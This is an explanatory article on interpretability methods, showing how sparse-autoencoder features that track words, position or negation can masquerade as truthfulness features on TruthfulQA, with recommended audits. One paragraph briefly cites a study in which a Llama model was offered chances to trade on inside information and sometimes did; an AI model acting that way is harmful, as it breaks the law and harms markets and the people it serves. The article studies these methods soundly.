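# Telling semantic features of language models from lexical and positional shortcuts in truthfulness experiments

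## Features, interventions and truthfulness scores

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A common tool for studying language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks the model's internal state into thousands of components called features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. They then switch it off or turn it up and record how the model's answers change. If the model's score on a truthfulness test changes, that does not necessarily mean the feature has something to do with truth. A feature that only marks the start of the input, or responds to one word or the end of a stock phrase, can also change the score.

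### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on controlling model behaviour, describes the standard design. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, an attention step carries information between positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron processes each position separately. The layer adds both results to the existing vector at each position, and this running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. A researcher can also add a vector to the stream.

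Through attention, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token is a special token placed at the start of every input. Because nothing comes before it, its vector in a given model and layer is the same whatever text follows.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one number per token, the logit, and a higher logit means a more likely next token. Writing $g(v)$ for the logit of token $v$, the probability is

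$$p(v) = \frac{e^{g(v)}}{\sum_u e^{g(u)}}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so experimenters mostly measure differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1.1 higher than another's is about three times as probable ($e^{1.1} \approx 3$).

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

An activation, in what follows, is the residual-stream vector at one position in one layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it has 2,304 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret, because, as *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) puts the problem, one neuron can mix several unrelated concepts and one concept can be spread over many neurons. An SAE looks for directions in the space instead, and for far more of them than the vector has entries (16,384 per layer in a common set for Gemma-2-2B). Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into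 a list of feature activations $a$, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i\, d_i.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero (some SAEs use stricter cut-offs). Each $d_i$ is a column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ and gives the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector which that feature contributes when it is active. Training pushes for two things at once, an accurate copy and few active features. In Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the quantity to minimise is the squared error of the copy plus a penalty on the summed feature activations, each weighted by the length of its decoder direction:

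$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i \,\|d_i\|.$$

This objective does not measure meaning. Training can therefore produce a feature for any pattern that recurs often enough to reduce the loss, whether that pattern is a word, a position or an idea.

In a toy example, each activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features. The decoder directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder uses the same directions with a bias of −0.2 each, and the decoder bias is zero. For the activation $x = (2.0, 0.5)$, the encoder computes 1.8, 0.3 and −1.8, then sets the negative value to zero. The copy is $1.8\,d_1 + 0.3\,d_2 = (1.8, 0.3)$, so the SAE misses a remainder of (0.2, 0.2). For another token, with $x = (-1.2, -1.6)$, only feature 3 is active, at 1.8, and the copy is (−1.08, −1.44).

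Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also fail to capture part of the variance in a commercial model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which left up to 35% outside the features.

### Ablation and steering

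An intervention changes one feature's activation and lets the model run on from there. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, write every version of it as a single edit to the residual stream. If feature $i$ has the activation $a_i$ and the experimenter wants it to have the value $\tau$, then

$$x' = x + (\tau - a_i)\,d_i.$$

Ablation sets $\tau$ to zero or to the feature's average activation. Steering sets $\tau = a_i + c$ for a chosen $c$, which adds $c$ times the decoder direction. A variant in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) clamps $\tau$ to the same value at every token, regardless of the feature's original activation.

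In the toy case, feature 1 has an activation of 1.8 at one token. Zero ablation there turns (2.0, 0.5) into (0.2, 0.5). If the feature's average is 0.4, ablation to the average gives (0.6, 0.5), and steering with $c = 3$ gives (5.0, 0.5). At the other token, feature 1 is inactive, so zero ablation leaves (−1.2, −1.6) unchanged. Steering moves it to (1.8, −1.6), and ablation to the average also moves it, to (−0.8, −1.6), if the experimenter applies the edit at every position. Zero ablation therefore tests the feature only where it was already active, whereas steering can add its direction in places where the model never uses it.

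The edit leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If an experimenter instead replaces the activation with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ minus one feature, this also removes the error, and that alone may change the truthfulness score.

### How a truthfulness test becomes a number

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced what has become the usual test of truthfulness. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and some people would answer each question falsely because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model tested answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The paper counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" passes. Every question comes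 with a source and several true and several false reference answers. The labels contain some noise. An outside checker who saw one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions disagreed with the labels on 7 of them, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of the mistakes were the checker's.

TruthfulQA's original main task was free writing, with people judging the answers. A multiple-choice format is far more convenient for experiments on features, and an early one, MC1, pairs one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones. Many of the incorrect answers paraphrase each other, which does no harm when the model scores each answer separately. However, it became common to show the model all the options together, which lets it do well by avoiding options that resemble one another. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) therefore introduced a two-choice version in *New, Improved Multiple-Choice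 TruthfulQA*, with one correct answer and one incorrect answer that they selected by hand to express the relevant misconception, matching length and format where possible. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that the file holds 790 such pairs, because 27 of the questions have no suitable incorrect answer, and that surface cues such as negation still separate many of the true answers from the false ones.

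The truthfulness margin is the model's score for the true answer minus its score for the false answer:

$$m = s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{false}}.$$

A positive margin means the model gives the true answer a higher score than any false one. How the score is defined depends on the set-up. Torop and colleagues show the model a question with two options labelled A and B, assign the correct letter at random, and take the letter with the higher logit as the model's answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues use a similar method for tests with more options, subtracting the highest logit among the wrong letters from the logit of the correct letter.

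Suppose the question is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" Option A is that nothing happens, which is true, and option B is that you may develop arthritis. At the answer position, the model gives A a logit of 14.2 and B a logit of 13.1 (these figures are invented, like all those in the worked examples here). The margin is 1.1, and the true answer gets 75% of the probability shared by the two letters. The experimenter then ablates a feature, and the logits become 13.6 and 14.0. The margin falls by 1.5 to −0.4, the true answer's share falls to 40%, and the model switches to the misconception. If the margin had started at 5.0, the same change would have left the answer as it was, and accuracy would not have changed. Margins therefore pick up effects that accuracy misses, including small ones of no importance.

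Suppose a feature pushes the model towards the letter A with a strength of 1.5, regardless of the question. Ablating it lowers the margin by 1.5 when A is the true answer and raises it by 1.5 when B is. If each letter is correct on 395 of the 790 questions, the average change is zero, but the average absolute change is 1.5. Reporting only the absolute change would make a preference for a letter look like a strong truthfulness feature.

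In the older scoring method, the experimenter gives the model the question without a list of options, feeds in each answer separately, and adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Each token contributes a negative number, so every extra token lowers the score. A false answer of five tokens at −1.2 each scores −6.0, and a true answer of nine tokens at −1.0 each scores −9.0. The margin, true minus false, is −3.0 even though the model assigned a higher probability to each token of the true answer. Under this scoring, a feature can change the margin by changing the probability of a single word in one of the answers.

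### Semantic features and three kinds of shortcut

A semantic feature is active when a meaning is present, across different wordings, and inactive when the usual words occur without that meaning. A feature for the correction of false beliefs should be active on "that is a myth", "no study has ever found this" and "people used to think so, wrongly", but inactive on "the Greek myth of Orpheus". Both conditions are needed because a feature that meets only the first may respond to much else as well as corrections, and one that meets only the second may respond to only one way of phrasing them.

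A shortcut is a lexical or positional cue that correlates with meaning in the test data and can substitute for it. Three kinds matter for truthfulness experiments.

A BOS feature has its strongest or only activation on the BOS token. If such a feature has an activation of 60 on that token in all 790 prompts and zero everywhere else, its activation is the same for every question and for either answer, so it cannot carry information about which answer is true. Ablating it still removes a large vector from a position that every later token can attend to, and the margin may fall on hundreds of questions because the model as a whole works less well. If the feature is also weakly active on other tokens, those activations should be examined separately. Features that activate elsewhere in the text can also encode only position. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes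 one in Gemma 2 9B that fires on every token following a punctuation mark.

A single-word detector fires on one word and its spelling variants, regardless of context. For example, a hypothetical feature for "myth", "Myth" and "myths" would be as active in text about the myth of Orpheus as in text about vaccine myths. In a collection of questions about misconceptions, the word will appear mostly where someone is correcting a misconception, so a researcher who reads only those examples will mislabel the feature as "debunking".

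The smashed mirror is an example of the third kind. A phrase-completion feature fires on or just before the last word of a memorised phrase. One for "seven years of bad luck" might fire on "bad" and raise the probability of "luck". Suppose ablating it lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.40. The false answer's log-probability score then falls by about 0.87, and the margin rises by the same amount. This doesn't show that ablation removed a falsehood from the model, because the feature responds to the wording of the phrase. It would not fire on a paraphrase of the same superstition ("breaking a looking-glass brings misfortune until the eighth year"), and it would still fire on the original phrase in a sentence that debunks it.

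### From a moved score to a claim about truth

A feature can change the truthfulness score when ablated without representing truth. Ablating any of the shortcut features above would change the score, and the effect would be causal. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted features that each correspond to one vocabulary item, in several models and several families of SAE. The deletions significantly lowered the model's logit for the feature's own token in 178 of the 208 layer conditions tested, so a purely lexical feature can have a solid causal effect. If the true answers to 60 of the 790 questions contain the word "myth", and ablating the "myth" detector lowers the margin on each of those questions by 0.8, the average margin over the whole test falls by 0.06 with no change on the other 730 questions. The average alone would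 not show how few questions were affected.

A large effect on the margin is also not enough to show that a feature is semantic, because features that mostly track the format of the test can have one. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, an existing method that picks features which help to predict wrong answers, and intervened on its picks in two Gemma 3 models. Interventions at the last token of the prompt moved the margin by an average of 1.76 in absolute value, against 0.24 for randomly chosen active features. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since HalluSAE's features were active hundreds of times more often than the random ones. Of the 711 features that the method relied on, 679 (95.5%) failed a screen for dependence on things like the option letter, the prompt template or the order of the answers, and interventions on them did not detectably turn more wrong answers into right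 ones.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined 248 candidate "reasoning" features that a few inserted tokens were not enough to explain, and classified none of them as genuine. The features fired on text that matched the right pattern but contained no reasoning, and failed to fire on reasoning that avoided the pattern. A language model guided the search for these counterexamples, so the count of zero depends partly on that procedure.

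According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can get the thing wrong. Damage after an ablation is evidence of use only if the ablation removed information about truth. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes this condition explicit by requiring that the intervention alter the information the state carries about the thing, and that behaviour concerning that thing change as a result. A feature active only on the BOS token has no such information to alter. The requirement that a state can get things wrong rules out the single-word detector as a representation of truth. A feature that represented truth would be mistaken if it fired on "the moon landing is a myth" as it does on true sentences, but a detector for the word "myth" would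 not be, because the word is there.

The statement "this is a truth feature" can be split into three claims that need different evidence. The firing claim is about which texts make the feature active and which do not. The effect claim is about how the logits change when someone changes the feature's activation, compared with the same change to control features of similar activity or size. The linking claim is that the effect follows from the meaning that makes the feature fire. Templeton and colleagues examine firing and effect separately, asking whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and whether intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. They acknowledge more difficulty in determining whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* supports separating firing from effect because it finds that some features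 are mainly sensitive to the input while others mainly affect the output. A list of texts on which a feature fires is therefore a poor guide to what ablating it will do.

The linking claim, that a feature's effect runs through its meaning, is the easiest to skip, since a feature can pass the tests of firing and effect and still fail this one. Suppose a feature fires on corrections of false beliefs in every wording, and ablating it lowers the average margin, but its decoder direction mostly raises the logit of the word "No", which begins many true answers in a test of misconceptions. This may be sensible for the model to compute, since the right reply to a misconception is often "no", but the feature is still promoting a word. To test for this, one can collect questions whose true answer begins with "Yes" and whose false answer begins with "No", score the answers as text, and ablate the feature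 again. The margin should fall on these questions too if the effect runs through the meaning, and rise if it runs through the word.

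## Checking what the truthfulness benchmark rewards

Before examining any feature, an experimenter should measure how well a classifier can score on the benchmark without any information about what is true. This requires only the answer texts and a very small classifier.

### Six surface features

Namjoo and colleagues ran this check on the two-choice TruthfulQA. They computed six numbers from each of its 1,580 answers, half of them true, and ignored the questions. Two of the numbers concern negation: how many negation words the answer contains, and whether it opens with one. The others are the rate of hedges such as "probably" or "usually", the number of words, their average length, and the share of distinct words. They rescaled each number to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a value $z_f$ for feature $f$, and fitted a logistic regression:

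$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f z_f)}}.$$

Five times, they fitted the weights $\beta$ on four fifths of the questions and tested on the rest, keeping both answers to each question on the same side of the split. The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) was 0.715. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so chance is 0.5. When they randomly swapped the labels within pairs, the AUC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the original result is very unlikely to be luck.

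Most of this comes from negation. Removing the count of negation words lowers accuracy by 6.4 points to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowers it by less than one point. Negation matters more than the 6.4-point drop suggests, because the classifier can still detect some of it from the opening word. Removing both negation features lowers the AUC to 0.592. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones.

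The cue arises because the test is about misconceptions. "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" presupposes that something happens. The misconception names an effect, and the true answer rejects the presupposition. Yes/no questions about popular errors work the same way. Namjoo and colleagues accept that a negative answer is often appropriate here, so the imbalance isn't simply careless drafting. It is still a problem for anyone studying features, because the test has few questions on which denial is the mistake. Denying everything would score well on this test but badly on a list of surprising facts.

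Switching to another benchmark may make the shortcut problem worse. On HaluEval QA, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, the same six features reach an AUC of 0.973, mainly because the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

### Length, hedging and the embedding result

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports a similar figure from a different method. Marín used a sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector (its embedding) and places related texts close together. The data were 817 TruthfulQA questions, each with one true and one false answer. Marín predicted that angles between embeddings cannot separate a false answer from a true one when the two share vocabulary and sentence frame. A logistic regression on the raw embeddings nevertheless reached a cross-validated AUROC of 0.731. Marín attributes this to writing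 style, because the true answers are longer and hedged while the false ones are shorter and more declarative.

The simpler methods did worse than chance, which is 0.5. Similarity between question and answer scored 0.365, so false answers tended to be closer to the question. A natural-language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, scored 0.311. Reversing the two rules gives 0.635 and 0.689, so both can serve as shortcuts. For example, someone who knew none of the facts could beat guessing by preferring the answer that resembles the question less.

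Marín did not test the style explanation separately, and the counts from Namjoo and colleagues only partly support it. In their data, true answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6, and hedges are rare in both, at roughly one for every twenty true answers. Removing the hedging feature lowers their AUC by 0.007. Negation seems a more likely source of most of the 0.731, and some of it may come from content, which embeddings also encode. The two studies used different versions of the answer pairs, so the comparison is only approximate.

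### Cleaning the pairs

Namjoo and colleagues also devised a way to remove the imbalance, called Audit-Prune. For each pair $i$ it takes the gap $\Delta z_{i,f}$ between the true and the false answer on feature $f$, and keeps only the gaps that point the same way as the average gap over the whole dataset. The pair's score is

$$b_i = \sum_{f\,\in\,\text{same direction}} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|.$$

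Suppose the negation count has a weight of 0.8, and the true answer's count is 1.5 standard deviations higher than the false one's. This adds 1.2 to the pair's score. If the true answer is shorter, against the general trend, length adds nothing. The algorithm deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any deleted pair that doesn't push the AUC above 0.53.

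The remaining 476 pairs form TruthfulQA-476, on which the surface classifier has an accuracy of 52.2% and an AUC of 0.528. Fourteen open models rank much as they do on the full test (a rank correlation of 0.915, against an average of 0.961 for random subsets of that size). But few pairs remain in some categories, with only 1 of 10 left on politics and 6 of 22 on superstitions, compared with 78 of 100 in "Misconceptions". A low AUC is also evidence only against shortcuts that these six features can detect from the answers alone.

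In the same paper, Namjoo and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on model activations. They had a language model write 131 pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer contained the negations and the hedge while the true answer was a bare assertion. They then trained classifiers on nine models' activations for TruthfulQA answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier picked the true answer in only 26.7% of the reversed pairs, far below chance. Training on the cleaned 476 pairs raised this to 45.0%, while training on a random 476 did not help (24.2%). Cleaning gave a statistically significant gain on the reversed pairs for five of the nine models, but made no significant difference for any of the nine on 131 naturally written pairs.

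The reversed answers are not always good English. One false answer, "Nobody towered over Napoleon more than his own guards", may be hard to interpret. Such sentences may cause some of the errors, but they cannot easily explain why the same classifier does better on the reversed answers after training on balanced data. A "truth" direction extracted from TruthfulQA activations may be partly a direction for denial.

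### How a change of style raises the score

Suppose an intervention adds 0.5 to the log probability of every negation word and has no other effect. (In reality other words would lose a little.) True answers contain 0.52 negation words on average and false ones 0.15. When the experimenter scores answers by summed log probability, the average margin rises by

$$0.5 \times (0.52 - 0.15) = 0.185.$$

If a question has a margin of −0.3, and its true answer has one negation word while its false answer has none, its margin rises to +0.2. The model now gets the question right, although nothing it computes about the subject has changed.

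Extra words have a smaller effect on the score. If the intervention adds 0.1 to the log probability of each word, answers that are 0.8 words longer on average gain only 0.08 more on average. Dividing each score by the number of words removes this effect.

Hedging matters most when the model writes freely, because an answer that asserts nothing counts as truthful. Experimenters therefore also measure informativeness, meaning whether the model answered the question at all. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) tested a steering method on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and found that as the intervention acted more strongly and on more parts of the network, the model chose truthful answers more often, but its written answers became less informative. The paper explains this by saying that the model internally encodes more truthfulness, but making the model more cautious would have the same two effects.

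### The dispute over inference-time intervention

The same ambiguity arose over *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early and influential steering paper. The researchers ran LLaMA models on TruthfulQA questions joined to true or false reference answers. At the last token, they recorded the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step, and trained a linear classifier on each head to tell true answers from false ones. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. For each of these, they subtracted the average output on false answers from the average on true ones. They added this difference to the head's output while the model wrote, scaled to 15 times the standard deviation along that direction. With Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

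In their post announcing the work, the researchers take the results as evidence that language models have a good grasp of real-world truth. Classifiers on the heads reached upwards of 83% accuracy, while the model's written answers were right only 30% of the time. Surface cues alone give about 69% on the two-choice version, so they don't obviously account for all of the 83%. The comparison is loose, though, because the researchers used the original answer lists and picked the best heads. The vectors also had some effect on other datasets. One commenter who was enthusiastic about the method called this transfer decent but wished it had been stronger.

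Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, read sample outputs and concluded that much of the improvement came from style. The steered model seemed humbler and better at avoiding TruthfulQA's traps. On this reading, the vector makes the model write like a careful person who hesitates to make unsupported claims. That does not require a direction for truth, although such a persona works better if the model knows the facts. A prompt asking the model to do well on the test might have the same effect. Goldowsky-Dill also estimated that the automatic judge, a fine-tuned GPT-3, misclassified perhaps 10–20% of answers. He was giving impressions, not counts, and he noted that the researchers had not claimed to have found a cleanly represented concept of truth.

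The way the vectors are built makes the style reading plausible. Let $t$ be the average difference in a head's output that comes from truth, and $n$ the change that one more negation word produces. If the effects simply add up, and the negation counts of the two-choice version apply, the difference between the averages is

$$\Delta = t + (0.52 - 0.15)\,n = t + 0.37\,n.$$

Steering with $\Delta$ then pushes the model towards denial, and perhaps also towards truth. Either push raises the TruthfulQA score, so the benchmark cannot separate them well.

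A test is more informative if denial gains little on it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports such a test, in which Llama-8B was steered on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA using directions from other datasets. Fourteen directions each came from one kind of data, and one general direction came from all of it. Most of the specific directions improved truthfulness, but the general one reduced it, and the one for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) reduced it even more. Steering can therefore improve factual answers on a test without myth-busting questions. This result does not validate the 2023 vectors, which would need the same test. Until then, the gain on TruthfulQA is weak evidence for either reading.

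### Procedure

1. Compute surface features from the answer text alone. The six above are a reasonable start, with punctuation or digits added where the test calls for them. A language model is unsuitable as the classifier, because it may know the facts. Namjoo and colleagues cite a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B that reached 83% on the two-choice test without the questions, and this figure may mix style with knowledge.

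2. Fit a logistic regression, keep each pair within one fold, and report its AUC and accuracy beside the result for randomly swapped labels. Accuracy alone misleads when the classes are unequal. Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023), in *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, classified GPT-3's own answers from 220 linguistic features with 75.6% accuracy, but 642 of the 836 answers were false, so always guessing "false" would have scored about 77%.

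3. Run the same check on the texts that supply the features or steering directions. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends this as a condition for accepting a steering dataset. On its own data, responses graded from cold to warm, seven surface features predicted which of three classes a response belonged to 65.6% of the time.

4. Sort the pairs into strata before looking at any feature: more negation words in the true answer, equal numbers, or more in the false answer. Do the same for length, and for hedging if there are enough cases. Save the labels with the data.

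5. Report every later change in the margin for each stratum as well as overall, and repeat the main result on a balanced subset such as TruthfulQA-476.

Strata are more useful than pruning alone because they keep all the questions and show where an effect occurs. The invented figures below are for two features whose ablation has the same average effect on the full test.

| Negation words | Pairs | Margin change, denial feature | Margin change, truth feature |
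|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More in the true answer | 300 | −0.90 | −0.26 |
| Equal | 420 | 0.00 | −0.26 |
| More in the false answer | 70 | +0.90 | −0.26 |
| All pairs | 790 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

The third row separates them most clearly, but it has the fewest pairs, at 70. If changes in the margin have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error for this row is $1.5/\sqrt{70} \approx 0.18$. A rise of 0.90 would be detectable, but a fall of 0.26 would be hard to tell from zero. The experimenter should therefore add more questions to this stratum before testing any features, each with a plain assertion as the true answer and a denial as the false one. An even effect across the strata would still not rule out other shortcuts, such as a preference for an option letter or a prompt format, which need separate tests.

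## How candidate features are ranked and labelled

An SAE with 16,384 features per layer has too many to inspect by hand. Researchers narrow them down by running the model on texts with known labels, such as true and false answers, and recording every feature's activation at every token. They pool these activations into one number per feature for each text, then score each feature by how closely that number follows the label or how strongly the feature affects the output. The few dozen highest-scoring features become candidates, and a language model usually writes a short description of each.

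### Pooling

Let $a_{t,i}$ be the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens. The usual ways to pool it are the maximum, the mean and the last token:

$$\max_t a_{t,i}, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_{t,i}, \qquad a_{T,i}.$$

The invented figures below are for a text of 20 tokens that starts with the BOS token and ends with a full stop.

| Feature | Where it fires | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
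|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BOS feature | 60 on the BOS token | 60 | 3.0 | 0 |
| "myth" detector | 8 on one word | 8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Full-stop feature | 5 on the final full stop | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Health-topic feature | 2 on each of the other 19 tokens | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |

Taking the maximum activation across tokens keeps a feature's peak strength but discards where the peak occurred and how often the feature fired. The mean doesn't show whether activation was concentrated or spread out, since a mean of 0.4 over 20 tokens could come from one token at 8 or from all 20 at 0.4. The mean of a feature that fires only on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token also falls as the text gets longer. Using only the last token discards all earlier activations.

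Reading the last token makes sense because attention can bring information there from the whole text. *Inference-Time Intervention* read its attention heads at that point. But the result then depends on how answers end. If a false answer ends in "seven years of bad luck" with no full stop, the last token is "luck", and a feature for the phrase can look like a feature for falsehood.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, give a mathematical argument for the maximum. They wanted to detect answers that contradict or go beyond the documents supplied to the model. Suppose a feature fires on each token with a small probability, $p_1$ in unfaithful answers and $p_0$ in faithful ones, and that a share $\pi$ of the answers is unfaithful. If firing is rare even over a whole answer, the maximum carries approximately

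$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{T\,(p_1-p_0)^2}{\bar p}$$

bits of information about the label, where $\bar p$ is the average of $p_1$ and $p_0$. The information grows with the length $T$, because a longer answer gives the feature more chances to fire.

The derivation assumes that both groups of answers have the same length. When the lengths differ, the maximum can separate the groups even if $p_1 = p_0$, since the chance of firing at least once in $T$ tokens is $1-(1-p)^T$. In HaluEval QA, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. At these lengths, counting each word as one token, a feature that fires at random on 2% of tokens would be active in about 20% of hallucinated answers and 4.5% of correct ones, so it would look like a hallucination feature.

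### Differences in means and frequencies

The simplest score is the average pooled activation $\bar a_i$ on true texts minus the average on false ones:

$$s_i = \operatorname{mean}(\bar a_i \mid \text{true}) - \operatorname{mean}(\bar a_i \mid \text{false}).$$

A feature that only detects a particular word gets a positive score if that word is more common in true answers. In the two-choice TruthfulQA, "no" occurs in 195 of the 790 true answers and 49 of the false ones. Suppose a detector for "no" has activation 10 on that word and 0 elsewhere. If we take its maximum activation in each answer, the mean is 2.47 on true answers and 0.62 on false ones, and the difference gives it a score of 1.85. A feature for correcting false beliefs that fired at the same strength on 150 true answers and 40 false ones would score only 1.39 and rank below it.

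Differences in topic or phrasing cause the same problem. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered it a chance to trade on inside information. They ranked features by the absolute difference in mean activation between prompts where it traded and prompts where it refused. The top features included ones labelled "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". They read this as a sign that the features capture ethical decision-making. But the labels name financial topics and data formats, and the prompts combined different phrasings, so the features may separate the prompts by wording.

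One remedy is to match the texts. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for personality features using pairs of sentences with opposite meanings but the same background and syntax. They pooled by the maximum and scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one side:

$$\Delta f_i = \bigl|\,P(\bar a_i > 0 \mid +) - P(\bar a_i > 0 \mid -)\,\bigr|.$$

Features that respond to the material shared by both sides of the comparison should fire equally often on each side and drop out of the ranking. Features that detect the words expressing the difference in meaning can remain, because those words still differ between the sides. Zhang and colleagues also found that features strongly correlated with the input did not always have a strong steering effect, and they accepted a feature only after steering with it at a range of strengths.

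*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) contrasts correct and incorrect answers to the same TruthfulQA question. It then steers with the resulting vector and reports the gain in accuracy on TruthfulQA's MC1 format. This comparison removes differences in topic, but denial is still more common among the correct answers. A feature that promotes denial could therefore be more likely to be selected, and could also raise the MC1 accuracy used to judge it.

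### Mutual information and sparse probes

Mutual information measures how much a feature's pooled activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Xiong and colleagues estimate it by sorting the activations into bins $b$. For a label $\ell$ that is either true or false,

$$I_i = \sum_b \sum_\ell p(b,\ell)\,\log_2 \frac{p(b,\ell)}{p(b)\,p(\ell)}.$$

With equal numbers of true and false answers, a perfect feature would have 1 bit of mutual information. The "no" detector has about 0.05 bits. Unlike a difference in means, mutual information is also high for a feature that is moderately active on true answers and either silent or very active on false ones. It can therefore detect more complicated relationships, including those with length or format. It doesn't show whether higher activation goes with true or false answers.

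A sparse probe scores features jointly. It is a classifier that may use only a small set $S$ of features, at most $k$ of them:

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+\sum_{i\in S} w_i \bar a_i)}}, \qquad |S|\le k.$$

Experimenters choose the features in $S$ either by penalizing the classifier's weights or by ranking the features and fitting the classifier to the best ones. RAGLens, the detector built by Xiong and colleagues, ranks features by mutual information and then fits a curve, rather than a single weight, for each selected feature. With Llama2-7B, it reached an AUC of 0.84 on one set of human-labelled answers and 0.88 on another.

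Features in a probe complement each other. On TruthfulQA, a feature for "no", one for "nothing" and one that tracks length could together reproduce much of the surface classifier, which uses no factual knowledge. If a semantic feature and a word detector fire on nearly the same answers, including both adds little to the probe's predictions, and training may keep only the detector because it predicts slightly better. A feature's absence from the probe is therefore weak evidence against it.

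A feature that predicts well may also have no effect on behaviour. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, the best single feature in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model separated known from unknown items with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with that feature alone had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched what it knew.

### Attribution scores

Attribution estimates what an intervention would do to the output. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt and computes the gradient of the truthfulness margin at each token, a vector $g_t$ that gives the slope of the margin with respect to each entry of the residual stream. One backward pass through the network provides these slopes for every feature at once. The estimated effect of zero ablation, averaged over $N$ prompts, is

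$$\alpha_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_t a^{(n)}_{t,i}\,\bigl(d_i \cdot g^{(n)}_t\bigr).$$

If the "myth" detector has an activation of 8 on a word, and moving one unit along its decoder direction there raises the margin by 0.1, ablating the detector lowers the margin on that question by an estimated 0.8. If the word occurs in 60 of the 790 questions, the estimated average effect across all 790 is −0.06.

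Experimenters should multiply activation by slope within each prompt, then average the products across prompts. Suppose a feature fires in one prompt out of ten, with an activation of 8 and a slope of 0.1, and the slope is zero in the other nine. The average effect is −0.08. Multiplying the average activation (0.8) by the average slope (0.01) gives −0.008, a tenth of the right answer.

Attribution is closer to what an ablation measures, but it also picks up any shortcut with a causal effect. A BOS feature with an activation of 60 and a slope of only 0.02 has an attribution of −1.2 on every question, twenty times the average for "myth". The single-token features that Cho and colleagues deleted usually affected the logit of their own token, so they can rank highly wherever that token appears in an answer.

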